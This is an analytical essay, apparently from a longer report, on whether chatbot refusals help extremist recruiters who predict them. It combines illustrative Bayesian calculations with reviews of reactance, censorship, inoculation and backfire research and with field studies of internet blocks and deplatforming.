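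Now suppose the user knows that chatbots refuse this wording 90% of the time anyway, because of a crude filter. The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the belief rises to only 10.5%. The same refusal has a different effect because the user has a different estimate of how often chatbots refuse for innocent reasons, and a person who knows little about filters may guess far too low. Audits can measure the actual rate, but the user will rely on their own guess unless somebody tells them the result.

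If a refusal raises the belief, an answer must lower it. The belief before the reply has to equal the average of the two possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each reply is:

P(H) = P(H | R) × P(R) + P(H | answer) × P(answer)

In the first example, the user expects a refusal with probability 0.275. An answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.80, or one sixteenth, and would reduce the user's belief from 10% to about 0.7%. A user who would count a refusal as proof of concealment but learn nothing from an answer is not treating the question as a fair test.

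The same rule exposes a tension in the account of recruitment by refusal, because a refusal can barely raise the belief of a target whom the recruiter has completely convinced to expect it. Belief after a refusal can never exceed P(H) / P(R), so someone who starts at 10% and is already 90% sure that the chatbot will refuse can rise to about 11% at most. The effect would be larger on a target who doubted the warning and decided to check.

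A different mistake is to count a repeated refusal as independent evidence. If the user asks again, gets a second refusal and applies the ratio of 4.75 once more, the belief reaches about 71%. But the same filter probably produced both refusals, so the second adds almost nothing. Similarly, in an example Nguyen borrows from Wittgenstein, a reader who looks through identical copies of one newspaper should not believe the headline more with each copy.

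A better second question would use different words. The boy could ask which companies own the largest newspapers in his country. A refusal would still be likely if someone were hiding the facts of media ownership, but he would probably get an answer if a filter had reacted to his original phrase. Yadav and colleagues found that most complete refusals disappeared once they removed the loaded wording, so an answer is more likely than another refusal.

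H is also broader than the claim the man wants the boy to accept. A company might avoid a subject because it fears bad publicity. That would hide information from users in a loose sense, but it would not mean that Jews control the media. Even a user who reasonably gave "the truth is being hidden" a 35% probability would need separate evidence about what the hidden truth was.

### When the recruiter also predicts an answer

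A careful recruiter will add a fallback to his prediction, for example by saying that the chatbot will refuse "or it will repeat the official line". This covers the reply that would otherwise have been the strongest evidence against him.

Suppose the fallback changes what the user expects if the truth is being hidden, from a refusal 95% of the time to a refusal 50% of the time and the official line the other 50%. If nothing is hidden, the user still expects a refusal 20% of the time and the ordinary account 80% of the time. An answer now has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.625, and lowers the user's belief that the truth is being hidden from 10% to about 6.5%. Without the fallback, an answer would have lowered that belief to 0.7%.

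The probabilities of the possible replies must add up to one, so any probability the recruiter gives to the official line has to come from what he gave to refusals. A refusal now has a likelihood ratio of only 2.5 and raises the belief from 10% to about 22%. The table shows the three cases, each starting from a belief of 10%. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the user expects | Refusal if truth hidden | Refusal if not | Belief after refusal | Belief after answer |
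|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent refusals are uncommon | 0.95 | 0.20 | 35% | 0.7% |
| This wording is nearly always refused | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Recruiter adds the fallback | 0.50 | 0.20 | 22% | 6.5% |

A consistent user cannot take both a refusal and an answer as confirmation, but a real user might do so without noticing the problem. The boy remembers the first half of the prediction if the chatbot refuses and the second half if it answers. The recruiter can even supply the fallback afterwards. In his reply to critics, which Butzer quotes, Begby imagines a speaker answering a contrary view with "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?!"

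The fallback weakens the case for engaging with such questions, because a good answer may persuade a warned user much less than its author hopes. In these examples, the gap between the user's belief after a refusal and after an answer shrinks from 34 percentage points to 15. But the fallback gives little support to refusing, since an answer still leaves the user less convinced than a refusal does. If the user came to expect the official line equally often whether or not the truth was hidden, the choice between answering and refusing would not change the user's belief in H. The developer would then have to decide on other grounds, such as the risk of harm and the needs of users who haven't been warned.

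The calculation also considers only whether the chatbot answers, not what it says, and so understates the value of a good answer. A reply that names the owners of a particular newspaper and explains how to look them up gives the boy something he can check for himself. The prediction that the chatbot "will repeat the official line" gives him no reason to dismiss what he finds in a company register. However, Nguyen argues that almost all evidence people have not gathered themselves depends on trust, so the register helps the boy only if he trusts it.

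### Trust in the recruiter as a forecaster

The refusal can also increase the boy's trust in the recruiter, which is separate from the calculation about the hidden truth, and it can do so even if it had an innocent cause. The recruiter may have typed "Who controls the media?" into the same chatbot a week earlier and seen it refuse. He would then have predicted the boy's result correctly without knowing anything about newspapers.

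The same formula applies to a different claim, "this man knows how chatbots behave". Suppose, again for illustration, that the boy gives this claim a 20% chance of being true. He thinks a man who knew would predict the reply correctly 90% of the time, and a man who was bluffing would be right 30% of the time. The ratio is 3, so a correct prediction raises the boy's confidence in the claim from 20% to about 43%. That increase is reasonable. If he later learned that a faulty filter had caused the refusal, he could give up the idea of a cover-up and still think that the man had predicted the refusal correctly.

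If nearly everyone who types the question gets a refusal, the prediction deserves much less credit. A bluffing man would be right 90% of the time, and a knowledgeable one perhaps 95%. The ratio is again about 1.06, so the boy's trust should rise only from 20% to 21%. Similarly, someone who predicts that a bank will ask for proof of identity has shown no inside knowledge of the bank. With the fallback included, the man's prediction covers nearly every reply the chatbot could give, so its success should not raise the boy's trust.

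The danger is that the boy may come to trust the man on unrelated subjects. Correctly predicting a chatbot's reply is some reason to trust the man about chatbots, but almost no reason to trust him about who owns the press or whom to blame for it. People do not always keep these subjects separate, especially when one friend is their source for all of them. Nguyen's cult leader benefits in this way, since each fulfilled prediction makes the members more willing to believe the next one.

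### Identity, emotion and loyalty

The formula describes someone who wants only to find out what is true. Sunstein and Vermeule describe other motives. Some people profess a conspiracy theory, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they want those around them to think well of them. Strong feelings also affect what people repeat. In experiments with urban legends, people were more likely to pass on versions that provoked disgust. Discussion also tends to push like-minded groups towards more extreme views, particularly when members share an identity and feel bound to each other.

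Other influences could matter more to the boy than a likelihood ratio. He may send the screenshot because he wants the recruiter's praise, or defend the theory because giving it up would mean losing a friend. The refusal might annoy him, a response psychologists study as reactance. The recruiter may also have warned him that people will try to protect him from extremist arguments, a tactic called meta-inoculation. Changing the model's starting probabilities could account for some of this, but nobody can infer those probabilities from a conversation log, and a lonely or angry boy may not revise them by any rule.

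Loyalty can also work against a recruiter. Nguyen describes how Derek Black's neo-Nazi father raised him to lead the movement, and how Black broadcast on white nationalist radio as a teenager. Most students at his college shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly gained his trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world. Nguyen thinks the friendship was the turning point, but this is one case, and he leaves open how anyone could build such trust reliably.

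## Laboratory experiments on censorship, reactance and advance warnings

Psychologists have tested how people react when someone withholds a message from them, warns them about one or corrects something they believe. The experiments used speeches, films and news articles rather than chatbots, but they suggest how the boy in the invented example might react to "I can't help with that."

He might want the missing answer more, agree more with the man's claim about the media, or trust the man more. These effects don't always occur together. Someone can be curious about a banned book without agreeing with it or admiring the person who recommended it. Trust matters most for recruitment, but experimenters have measured it less than the other two.

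### Reactance theory

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or feel they might lose it, become motivated to get it back. He called this motivation reactance. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, reviews the theory, which has four steps:

1. A person believes they are free to do, think or feel something. They must know about the freedom and feel able to use it.
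2. Something makes the freedom harder to use, or removes it completely.
3. The person becomes agitated and driven to act. This arousal is stronger when the freedom matters more to them.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom.

People can restore a freedom directly, by doing what someone has forbidden. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American students who drank more after the rise in the drinking age from 18 to 21 made them too young to drink legally. People can also restore it indirectly, for instance by liking the forbidden thing more or thinking less of whoever forbade it.

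The boy believed he could ask a chatbot about the media, and the refusal removed that option, at least in that conversation. He might reword the question, which wouldn't help the recruiter. He might think worse of the company, which could help the recruiter a little. Or he might begin to favour the claim he believes the company is keeping from him. Even then, his new view of the media wouldn't necessarily change what he thinks of the recruiter.

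A recruiter's warning could weaken reactance. According to Reynolds-Tylus, a person feels no reactance over a freedom they never thought they had. If the recruiter convinces a boy that the chatbot will never answer, the boy has no expectation of an answer to lose. Similarly, *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) reports that in research by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), people rationalised a restriction that was certain to take effect but reacted against one that might not. But the warning might also lead the boy to see a routine error message as a deliberate attempt to control him. Brehm's theory does not predict which effect would be larger.

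Reactance also depends on a person's prior state of mind. In a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel, a controlling message produced the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain before reading it. People who felt uncertain showed no more reactance to a controlling message than to a supportive one. A boy who is still unsure what to think about the media might therefore mind a refusal less than someone with firm views.

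Explaining a restriction seems to delay the reaction without preventing it. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined being stopped from visiting a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rate rose immediately if the restriction seemed inappropriate, and later if they heard reasons for it. An explained refusal might likewise give the boy a moment to think, although one cannot tell from heart rates what he would conclude.

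In other studies that Steindl and colleagues review, people felt reactance on someone else's behalf when they only watched or read about the restriction. This reaction was slower and seemed to need more thought, because it weakened when people had to memorise a seven-digit number at the same time. The boy's screenshot could therefore annoy members of the gaming server who have never asked a chatbot about the media. If the recruiter posts it himself, he can also tell them in a caption what the refusal means.

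### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. When a persuasive message failed, they too often just named reactance as the cause, as Reynolds-Tylus points out, and this made the theory hard to disprove.

Dillard and Shen (2005) developed the measure of reactance that most communication researchers now use. In two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, participants read messages that threatened their freedom to a greater or lesser degree. They rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated each message made them, from 0 to 4. They also wrote down what they had thought while reading, and research assistants counted the relevant negative thoughts.

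Dillard and Shen then compared four descriptions of reactance: anger alone, negative thoughts alone, both with separate effects, and both as a single mixed state. The last description fitted the data best. Rains (2013) came to the same conclusion in a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 20 studies covering 4,942 people.

Researchers also ask whether people felt the message threatened their freedom, since a reader can get angry for other reasons, such as bad grammar. Frustration ratings in user studies of chatbots are therefore limited evidence of reactance. When Zheng and colleagues asked people how frustrating they found a refusal, they measured something close to the anger in reactance, but people can also be frustrated just because a product didn't work.

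The average effects are modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, compared forceful wording with gentler wording. It reports its results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

- forceful wording and anger: .21;
- forceful wording and negative thoughts: .17;
- forceful wording and reactance overall: .20;
- anger and persuasion: −.23;
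- negative thoughts and persuasion: −.18.

With two groups of equal size, a correlation of .20 means that readers of the forceful message felt, on average, about 0.4 standard deviations more reactance than the other group. The effect on persuasion is probably smaller. If forceful wording reduced persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between wording and persuasion would be roughly .21 × −.23, or about −.05.

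A second meta-analysis, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), covered 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. Its findings broadly fit the theory but varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and failed persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and that the number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted.

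These studies measure agreement with advice such as "you must floss every day". A blunt refusal contains no advice or position that the boy could resist. The results are more relevant when a chatbot lectures him as it refuses, for example by saying that he must not ask such questions.

### Censored speeches

Three experiments from the 1970s resemble a chatbot refusal more closely, because someone stopped the participants from hearing a message. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) reports one of them and describes the two earlier ones.

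In the earliest experiment, Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones (1971) told students that they would not hear a planned speech because the dean had censored it. These students agreed with the speech's position more than students who had only given their opinion. The effect did not depend on whether students had initially agreed with the position.

The result has two possible explanations. According to reactance theory, the students were defending their freedom to hold the position. According to balance theory, people prefer to agree with those they like and disagree with those they dislike, so the students may just have disliked the dean. If balance theory is right, a chatbot's refusal should help a recruiter mainly with people who already dislike technology companies, whereas if reactance theory is right, it could help with almost anyone.

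Worchel and Arnold (1973) tested the two explanations by telling students with neutral views on the topic that either a group they liked or a group they disliked had banned the speech. Whichever group had banned it, the students wanted to hear the speech more and moved towards its position, as reactance theory predicts.

In another version, the experimenter said he would ignore the ban and play the speech anyway. This time, the students' reactions depended on their view of the censor. Compared with students who had heard nothing about a ban, those who disliked the censor wanted to hear the speech more and agreed with it more, while those who liked the censor wanted to hear it less and agreed with it less. A user who can get an answer from another chatbot is in a similar position, so their opinion of the company that refused might matter more than the refusal itself.

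The 1975 experiment was larger, with 194 students at the University of North Carolina. The researchers excluded seven of them for suspecting the deception. The students expected to hear one of two tapes. One argued that police should never be allowed on campuses, which students generally opposed. The other argued that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which they generally supported.

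The experimenter then said that a group had objected and he could not play the tape. For some students the censor was the campus YM-YWCA, a Christian association that students liked, and for others it was the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation that they disliked. Some students also heard that the censor had just completed a two-year study of the subject, a detail meant to make the censor seem expert.

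Control groups expected to hear a tape and were told nothing about censorship. In the censored groups, a second experimenter, who did not know what each student had heard, later collected opinions in what looked like an unrelated survey. The table gives average ratings of the speech, from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree).

| Censor | Police speech (students opposed it) | Dormitory speech (students supported it) |
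|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 16.44 | 7.21 |
| Liked group, with a study | 17.52 | 5.00 |
| Liked group, no study | 12.42 | 4.86 |
| Disliked group, with a study | 10.95 | 5.42 |
| Disliked group, no study | 11.50 | 4.99 |

In three of the four cases, censoring the police speech moved students from clear disagreement to about the middle of the scale, leaving them undecided rather than persuaded. Students who already favoured mixed dormitories came to favour them somewhat more, whoever the censor was.

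The desire to hear the tape followed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little), the control group for the dormitory tape averaged 10.46. Seven of the eight censorship groups averaged between about 4.8 and 5.9, so these students were much keener to hear the tape. The exception was again the condition in which the liked, expert group had banned the police speech. Those students averaged 13.86 and wanted to hear the tape less than their control group did.

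The effect disappeared only when students liked the censor, had reason to think it expert and already disagreed with the speech. Before he met the man, the boy may have felt much the same about the chatbot and the conspiracy theory. The man can try to change all three attitudes by calling the company dishonest, saying that its chatbot follows orders and doesn't know the subject, and making the theory seem plausible. If the experiment's results apply to chatbots, these weeks of persuasion could make a later refusal backfire even if the man never predicted it. This is speculation, because the students arrived with their opinions of the two groups already formed.

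Worchel and colleagues also asked the students to rate how much they liked the censor, from 1 (like) to 10 (dislike). The YM-YWCA averaged 3.27 among control students and 4.21 after it had censored a speech. It was still far more popular than the John Birch Society, which averaged 7.54 whether or not it had censored anything. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, that students expected censorship from the John Birch Society but not from the YM-YWCA. By that reasoning, a boy who expects a chatbot to refuse might think no worse of it for refusing.

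The researchers conclude that censors gain nothing by explaining themselves, because students reacted differently to the liked expert and the liked non-expert but did not think either had a better reason. This one comparison is weak support for that conclusion. The students who heard about the two-year study also heard that the censor was withholding the speech only until it had analysed the results, so they may have responded to the censor's expertise, to this explanation or to the prospect of hearing the speech later.

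The size of the effects is another reason for caution. The researchers analysed the average of each small group of students, with only six groups in each condition. Assuming each group had four members who answered independently, the desire for the tape rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. That is nearly four times the average effect of forceful wording on reactance in the recent meta-analysis. A real ban may well provoke people more than a forcefully worded leaflet does, but small experiments tend to exaggerate effects when researchers publish mainly the striking results.

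The chatbot's refusal also differs from the YM-YWCA's ban, which stopped students from hearing somebody else's argument. The chatbot withholds only its own answer, and the boy has already heard the man's argument. Reactance might only make him want the chatbot's view of who controls the media, which could be a rebuttal. For the refusal to increase his agreement with the man, he must also assume that the missing answer would have supported the man, an assumption the man's warning encourages.

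The three experiments are evidence that censorship can increase interest in a message and agreement with it, but none of them measured trust in the speaker. The students never heard the tape, and the 1975 report doesn't say that they learned anything about the person on it.

### Warning labels

A refusal that calls a subject harmful resembles a warning label. Bushman and Stack (1996) studied whether warnings on violent television programmes put viewers off (the "tainted fruit" effect) or attract them (the "forbidden fruit" effect). The warnings made people more interested in watching, which favoured the forbidden fruit effect.

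The effect of warning labels seems to depend on age. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt et al., 2012) cites an overview of research on age ratings and content warnings for media, which found that these labels made products more attractive to children and adolescents aged 8 to 17 but may put off children under 8. The boy is fifteen, so he is in the age group that the labels attracted.

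This research is about what makes people want to see restricted material. A teenager can choose a film because of its age rating without believing anything the film claims or trusting the friend who told him about it. If a chatbot's refusal works the same way, it might lead the boy to look for more material about the media, and what he came to believe would depend on what he found.

### Advance warnings and inoculation

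Psychologists have separately studied the two parts of a recruiter's warning: that someone will try to persuade you ("They will try to talk you out of this"), and what topic and position they will argue ("They will say it is an antisemitic myth"). *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reviews research on both.

Wood and Quinn cite an earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies by Benoit (1998), in which people who had been warned were less persuaded by the message than people who had not. The average correlation was .18, about as strong as the effect of forceful wording on reactance. Benoit found much the same resistance under various conditions. However, they also cite Eagly and Chaiken (1993), who thought that the effects of the two kinds of warning varied widely with the details.

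In these experiments, participants received the message after the warning, and researchers measured how much they agreed with the message. The results suggest that a boy who had been warned would find a good answer somewhat less convincing, but they cannot show how he would respond if the chatbot gave no answer.

Inoculation adds arguments to the warning. The idea dates from the 1960s and borrows from vaccination. People see a weak version of an argument together with a rebuttal, and are then better able to resist the full version. *Inoculation Theory*, an overview of the research, calls the supplied rebuttal "refutational preemption" and distinguishes it from counterarguing, in which people go on to produce their own arguments.

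A recruiter can use inoculation too. If he tells the boy that journalists will call his theory a myth and then explains why they are wrong, the boy has a ready answer to their rebuttal. Evidential preemption, as Begby describes it, only requires the recruiter to say that others will disagree. Inoculation may last longer, because the boy can repeat the arguments when the recruiter is not there.

The closest laboratory parallel is Banas and Miller's (2013) *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda*, an experiment with about 300 participants. It used *Loose Change: Final Cut*, a film claiming that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a conspiracy within the United States. Before the film, some participants received an inoculation that rebutted its factual claims, and others received one that criticised its logic. Both made people more resistant to the film, and the factual version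 worked better.

Banas and Miller also tested a meta-inoculation, which warned people about the inoculation message before they read it. The inoculation then gave less protection against the film. In the invented example, the man's warning corresponds to the meta-inoculation and a chatbot's rebuttal to the inoculation. The experiment therefore supports one part of the account, that warning people about a truthful message beforehand can weaken it.

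But participants in the experiment did receive a rebuttal, so it supports the recruiter's fallback prediction, that the chatbot will "repeat the official line", more directly than his prediction of a refusal. Banas and Miller measured resistance to the film's claims, so their results also don't show whether a successful warning increases trust in the person who gives it. And their participants hadn't been friends for weeks with the person warning them. The boy's friendship with the man might make him more receptive to the man's warning than any participant was to the experimenters'.

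In *Vaccinating Against Hate*, Kurt Braddock tested inoculation against extremist propaganda. Participants read either an inoculation message or a control message, and then propaganda from a left-wing or right-wing extremist group. Inoculated participants found the extremist group less credible and felt more reactance, and people who felt more reactance were less willing to support the group.

This study measured something close to trust in the person promoting the material, and the inoculation reduced it. It also shows that reactance can work against extremists. A recruiter who tells a target which mosque to avoid or which friends to drop restricts that person's freedom, and some targets may resent it. If someone points this out to the boy before the recruiter has won his loyalty, he might resist the recruiter instead of the chatbot.

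Inoculation may still help people who already hold conspiracy beliefs. In *Analyzing the prophylactic and therapeutic role of inoculation to facilitate resistance*, Mason, Compton and colleagues (2023) ran a two-phase experiment and found that inoculated participants had more negative attitudes towards conspiracy theories in general. In the second phase, they also scored lower on general conspiracy belief. The result may not carry over to the boy, because agreeing less with conspiracy theories in a questionnaire is easier than rejecting one that a friend has spent weeks explaining.

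### The backfire effect

One argument for refusing is that correcting a false belief might strengthen it. This fear comes largely from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In one of its experiments, students read an invented news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some students read a version that added that an official report had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction believed more strongly that Iraq had possessed the weapons than conservatives who did not read it.

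This pattern became known as the backfire effect, although the original evidence was mixed. In a follow-up experiment, the correction about weapons did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, but a correction about tax cuts did. A correction about stem-cell research did not make liberals more convinced of the false claim.

Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 political issues. They chose polarised issues on which a backfire seemed likely, but found none.

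Later reviews agree that the backfire effect is uncommon. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) concluded that it was not robust and that unreliable measures of belief might explain some apparent cases. Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that backfire effects seemed to be rare. He thought false beliefs more likely last because the benefits of corrections fade and people keep hearing the false claims from politicians and media they trust.

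These findings weaken the argument that a chatbot should refuse because answering would make matters worse. They don't show that refusing makes matters worse, because they are about corrections. If corrections rarely backfire, that may be because most people accept at least some of the evidence in them, whereas the boy who reads "I can't help with that" is given no evidence.

The control groups in correction experiments do not fill this gap, because their members read the false claim without a correction but neither asked for one nor saw one withheld. A chatbot user who asks a direct question and gets a refusal knows that the chatbot has withheld an answer. The difference between a correction and no correction could therefore be smaller or larger than the difference between an answer and a refusal.

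In the censorship experiments, people who saw that a message was being withheld moved towards its position, compared with people who did not see this. But these findings need to be tested with far larger samples before researchers rely on them heavily. Nyhan and Reifler also used students when they found a striking backfire effect, which disappeared when other researchers looked for it in samples of that size.

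Correction experiments also seldom begin with someone the participants trust telling them that the correction will be a lie. Banas and Miller's results suggest that such a warning would probably make a correction less persuasive, but that doesn't mean the correction would backfire. In the earlier calculation, an answer still lowered the user's belief after the recruiter had added his fallback.

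## Field studies of bans and state censorship

When governments or technology companies block or ban websites, groups or speakers that people follow every day, researchers can observe what thousands of people do over weeks or months, instead of asking students about a cancelled speech. Most of these field studies lack random assignment, and none of those described here involves a chatbot.

### China's block of Instagram

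China's Great Firewall stops people on the mainland from opening many foreign websites. They can get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer abroad. Estimates of the share of internet users who did so in 2014 range from 3% to 15%. Twitter and Facebook had been blocked for years, but Instagram was open until 29 September 2014, when the government suddenly blocked it three days after protests began in Hong Kong.

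Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, credit Hobbs and Roberts with documenting how China's block of Instagram led many people to browse other banned sites for the first time. Hobbs and Roberts sampled Instagram posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of people in the sample who posted on an average day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it. The 53% who remained must have been using VPNs. Overnight, VPN Express rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

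A VPN also opens other blocked sites, and many of the new users visited them. On the day of the block, the number of people on the mainland opening Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia got about 160,000 extra views, although Hobbs and Roberts could not tell how many came from the mainland. Views rose for pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square as well as pages about Hong Kong.

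The block is a better explanation for the jump in Twitter use on the mainland than demand for news about the protests. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, and it barely rose on the mainland during the first two days of protest.

Hobbs and Roberts call the result a gateway effect and distinguish it from reactance. Instagram's audience roughly halved, when it should have grown if the block had made the app more attractive. The people who stayed were those with the most likes and comments to lose. Almost 80% of the first accounts that newcomers to Twitter followed were about entertainment, the arts or sport, so politics did not draw them there either. But by their second day, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users.

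Some of this interest lasted, but the block politicised only a minority of the very large group of people who joined Twitter in the following week. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the users discussing him included about three times as many people from that group as normal sign-up numbers would predict. Sign-ups that week had risen about sixfold, however, so a typical newcomer was less likely to discuss him than other users were.

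### Free access in Beijing

Chen and Yang tested the opposite change by giving people access to long-blocked sites. In late 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used a VPN or similar tool. They randomly gave 963 of the others a free, fast VPN for 18 months, and encouraged 650 of these to read foreign news.

Of the students who received only the VPN, 55% activated it. The same lottery gave some students a free account with a video streaming service, and 86% of them activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the students who actively used the VPN without encouragement regularly read foreign news sites, even though about 69% had said at the start that they did not completely trust the central government.

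The encouragement had two phases, each lasting two months. First, newsletters introduced blocked news sites and explained that domestic outlets often reported sensitive events differently. The students hardly responded. Then Chen and Yang offered students US$2.50 for each quiz question they answered correctly. Students could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. During this phase, students who had activated the VPN spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on that site.

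Many students kept reading after the payments stopped. By the end, students who had received both the VPN and the encouragement knew more about censored events, trusted foreign news outlets more and were more sceptical of the Chinese government. About 23% of them paid to renew the VPN.

The weak response to the newsletters counts against a simple version of the recruitment account. Telling these students that their media left things out did not make them look for the missing information, even with a free VPN. A warning from a friend might work better than a researcher's newsletter, and a recruiter's target can question a chatbot in seconds. But some people who hear a recruiter's warning will probably never test it.

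Students came to trust foreign outlets more after reading them, while the control group lived under the same censorship without reading them. A target who follows a recruiter's links for several weeks might similarly come to trust those sources, whether or not a chatbot ever refuses him.

### Sudden loss and familiar restriction

People in both studies started with little appetite for political news, but the Instagram users had suddenly lost a service where they had followers and conversations, and China had no close substitute. Most of the students had no habit of reading foreign newspapers, so the firewall had not interrupted one. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for getting round censorship, makes the same point about the Instagram users, noting that they could have downloaded a VPN earlier but did so only after the block.

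Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked material is hard to replace and people are unlikely to be punished for evading the block. They note that China slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely, which may have given users time to gradually stop using them.

The contrast between the two studies is suggestive but not experimental, since one covers a photo-sharing site with users across China and the other covers news and students at two universities. An episode in Beijing allows a fairer comparison. In April 2016 the firewall blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, and a subgroup of students who recognised this spent significantly more time on the magazine. Chen and Yang compare this to the forbidden fruit effect. But students who noticed the block may already have been interested in the magazine, so their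 extra reading is weak evidence about everyone else.

A sudden event can also increase demand for tools that evade censorship. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, linked the pandemic to greater use of tools for getting around the country's firewall.

A chatbot refusal can be either a sudden loss or a familiar restriction. Someone who has always got answers to homework questions may find "I can't help with that" jarring, while someone who knows that the chatbot avoids certain subjects may not mind. The boy in the invented example also has someone encouraging him to care about the answer, which most of the Beijing students lacked. David Yang told the American Economic Association that people who want to weaken censorship "need to tell people where to look," and recruiters can also do this.

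### Removing an organisation's leaders

The clearest social media evidence about how a ban affects different groups comes from Facebook. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when the company simultaneously removed several hundred accounts belonging to the known core members of a hate organisation. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta does not share the individual-level data, so outsiders cannot fully check the results.

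Thomas and Wahedi followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' posts. The removals happened on different dates, so the researchers could compare people whose organisation had already been removed with people whose organisation was still active. They argue that the dates depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, not on how the audience was behaving.

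Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, as measured by Facebook's automatic classifier. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item fewer a day, a drop of about a tenth. They also saw less hate from people Facebook had not removed, so the loss of the removed people's posts does not explain the whole drop.

The average combines two different reactions. People who had been least attentive to the organisation saw less hateful material and posted less of it. The quarter who had viewed its posts most at first saw and posted more, and also interacted more with each other. When Thomas and Wahedi extended the study from 44 to 73 days, they found that this group's exposure and posting had fallen too. The short backlash did not appear in one of their alternative statistical models, so it is less certain than the overall decline.

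A recruiter's potential targets are more likely to be in the wider audience than in the core, and the removals seem to have helped that audience, at least on Facebook. But the researchers could not see whether people found the organisations elsewhere, and a count of hateful posts does not directly measure belief or trust.

When a campaign disrupted a hate forum for several weeks, about 87% of casual users left but half the core members stayed, according to research in HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities*. Overall activity fell by about half, but the disruption also drew newcomers, whose posts became more toxic during their first weeks.

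### Communities that move to their own sites

Banning a whole community can push its members onto a site with looser rules. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied two such moves from the discussion site Reddit in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). Members of r/Incels, a misogynist forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of a partner, moved to incels.co after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to thedonald.win after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020.

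The researchers compared the 120 days before each restriction with the 120 days after it. The table gives the immediate change in daily activity as a percentage of the average before the restriction.

| Daily measure | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New members | −30% | −150% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

The fall can exceed 100% because the Incels forum had been growing quickly. The researchers projected that growth to the date of the ban and measured the drop from there, not from the earlier average.

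Posts per user rose after the move mainly because less active members stayed behind, though the rise could be mistaken for growing dedication. The researchers matched usernames across both sites and found 8,651 users from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. These users had been unusually active on Reddit but became less active after the move. A typical matched user from The_Donald posted about 43% less.

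The tone of the posts is harder to explain. Among matched users from The_Donald who had written toxic posts in both periods, the share of posts a classifier rated toxic rose by about 32% on average. They also used "we" and "they" more, which the researchers treat as possible signs of group identity and hostility to outsiders. Toxicity did not change significantly among the matched Incels users.

The study followed the same people before and after the move, so differences in who migrated cannot fully explain the change. But it had no comparison group of similar people who kept their forum. The move also freed users from Reddit's moderators, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest may account for the increase in toxicity. If so, some people were just writing what they had already been thinking.

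Other research suggests that committed users can move to new platforms fairly easily. In a working paper described by Thomas and Wahedi, the political scientist Tamar Mitts found that banned organisations can rebuild elsewhere. When the fringe network Parler went offline in early 2021, rivals such as Gab and Rumble gained users. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a panel of 112,705 people, overall activity on fringe social media rose while Parler was down.

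People banned from Twitter were also more likely to stay on Gettr, another alternative network, than people who still had accounts on both sites. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, report that the two groups posted similar content there. This is consistent with the banned users staying because they had fewer places to go.

*Subdued but unbroken*, a study of about 9,000 Twitter users who supported the far-right Proud Boys, found that banning the group did little to reduce its followers' cohesion. Conspiracy communities may be especially hard to break up. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that a banned conspiracy community held together better than a banned hate community.

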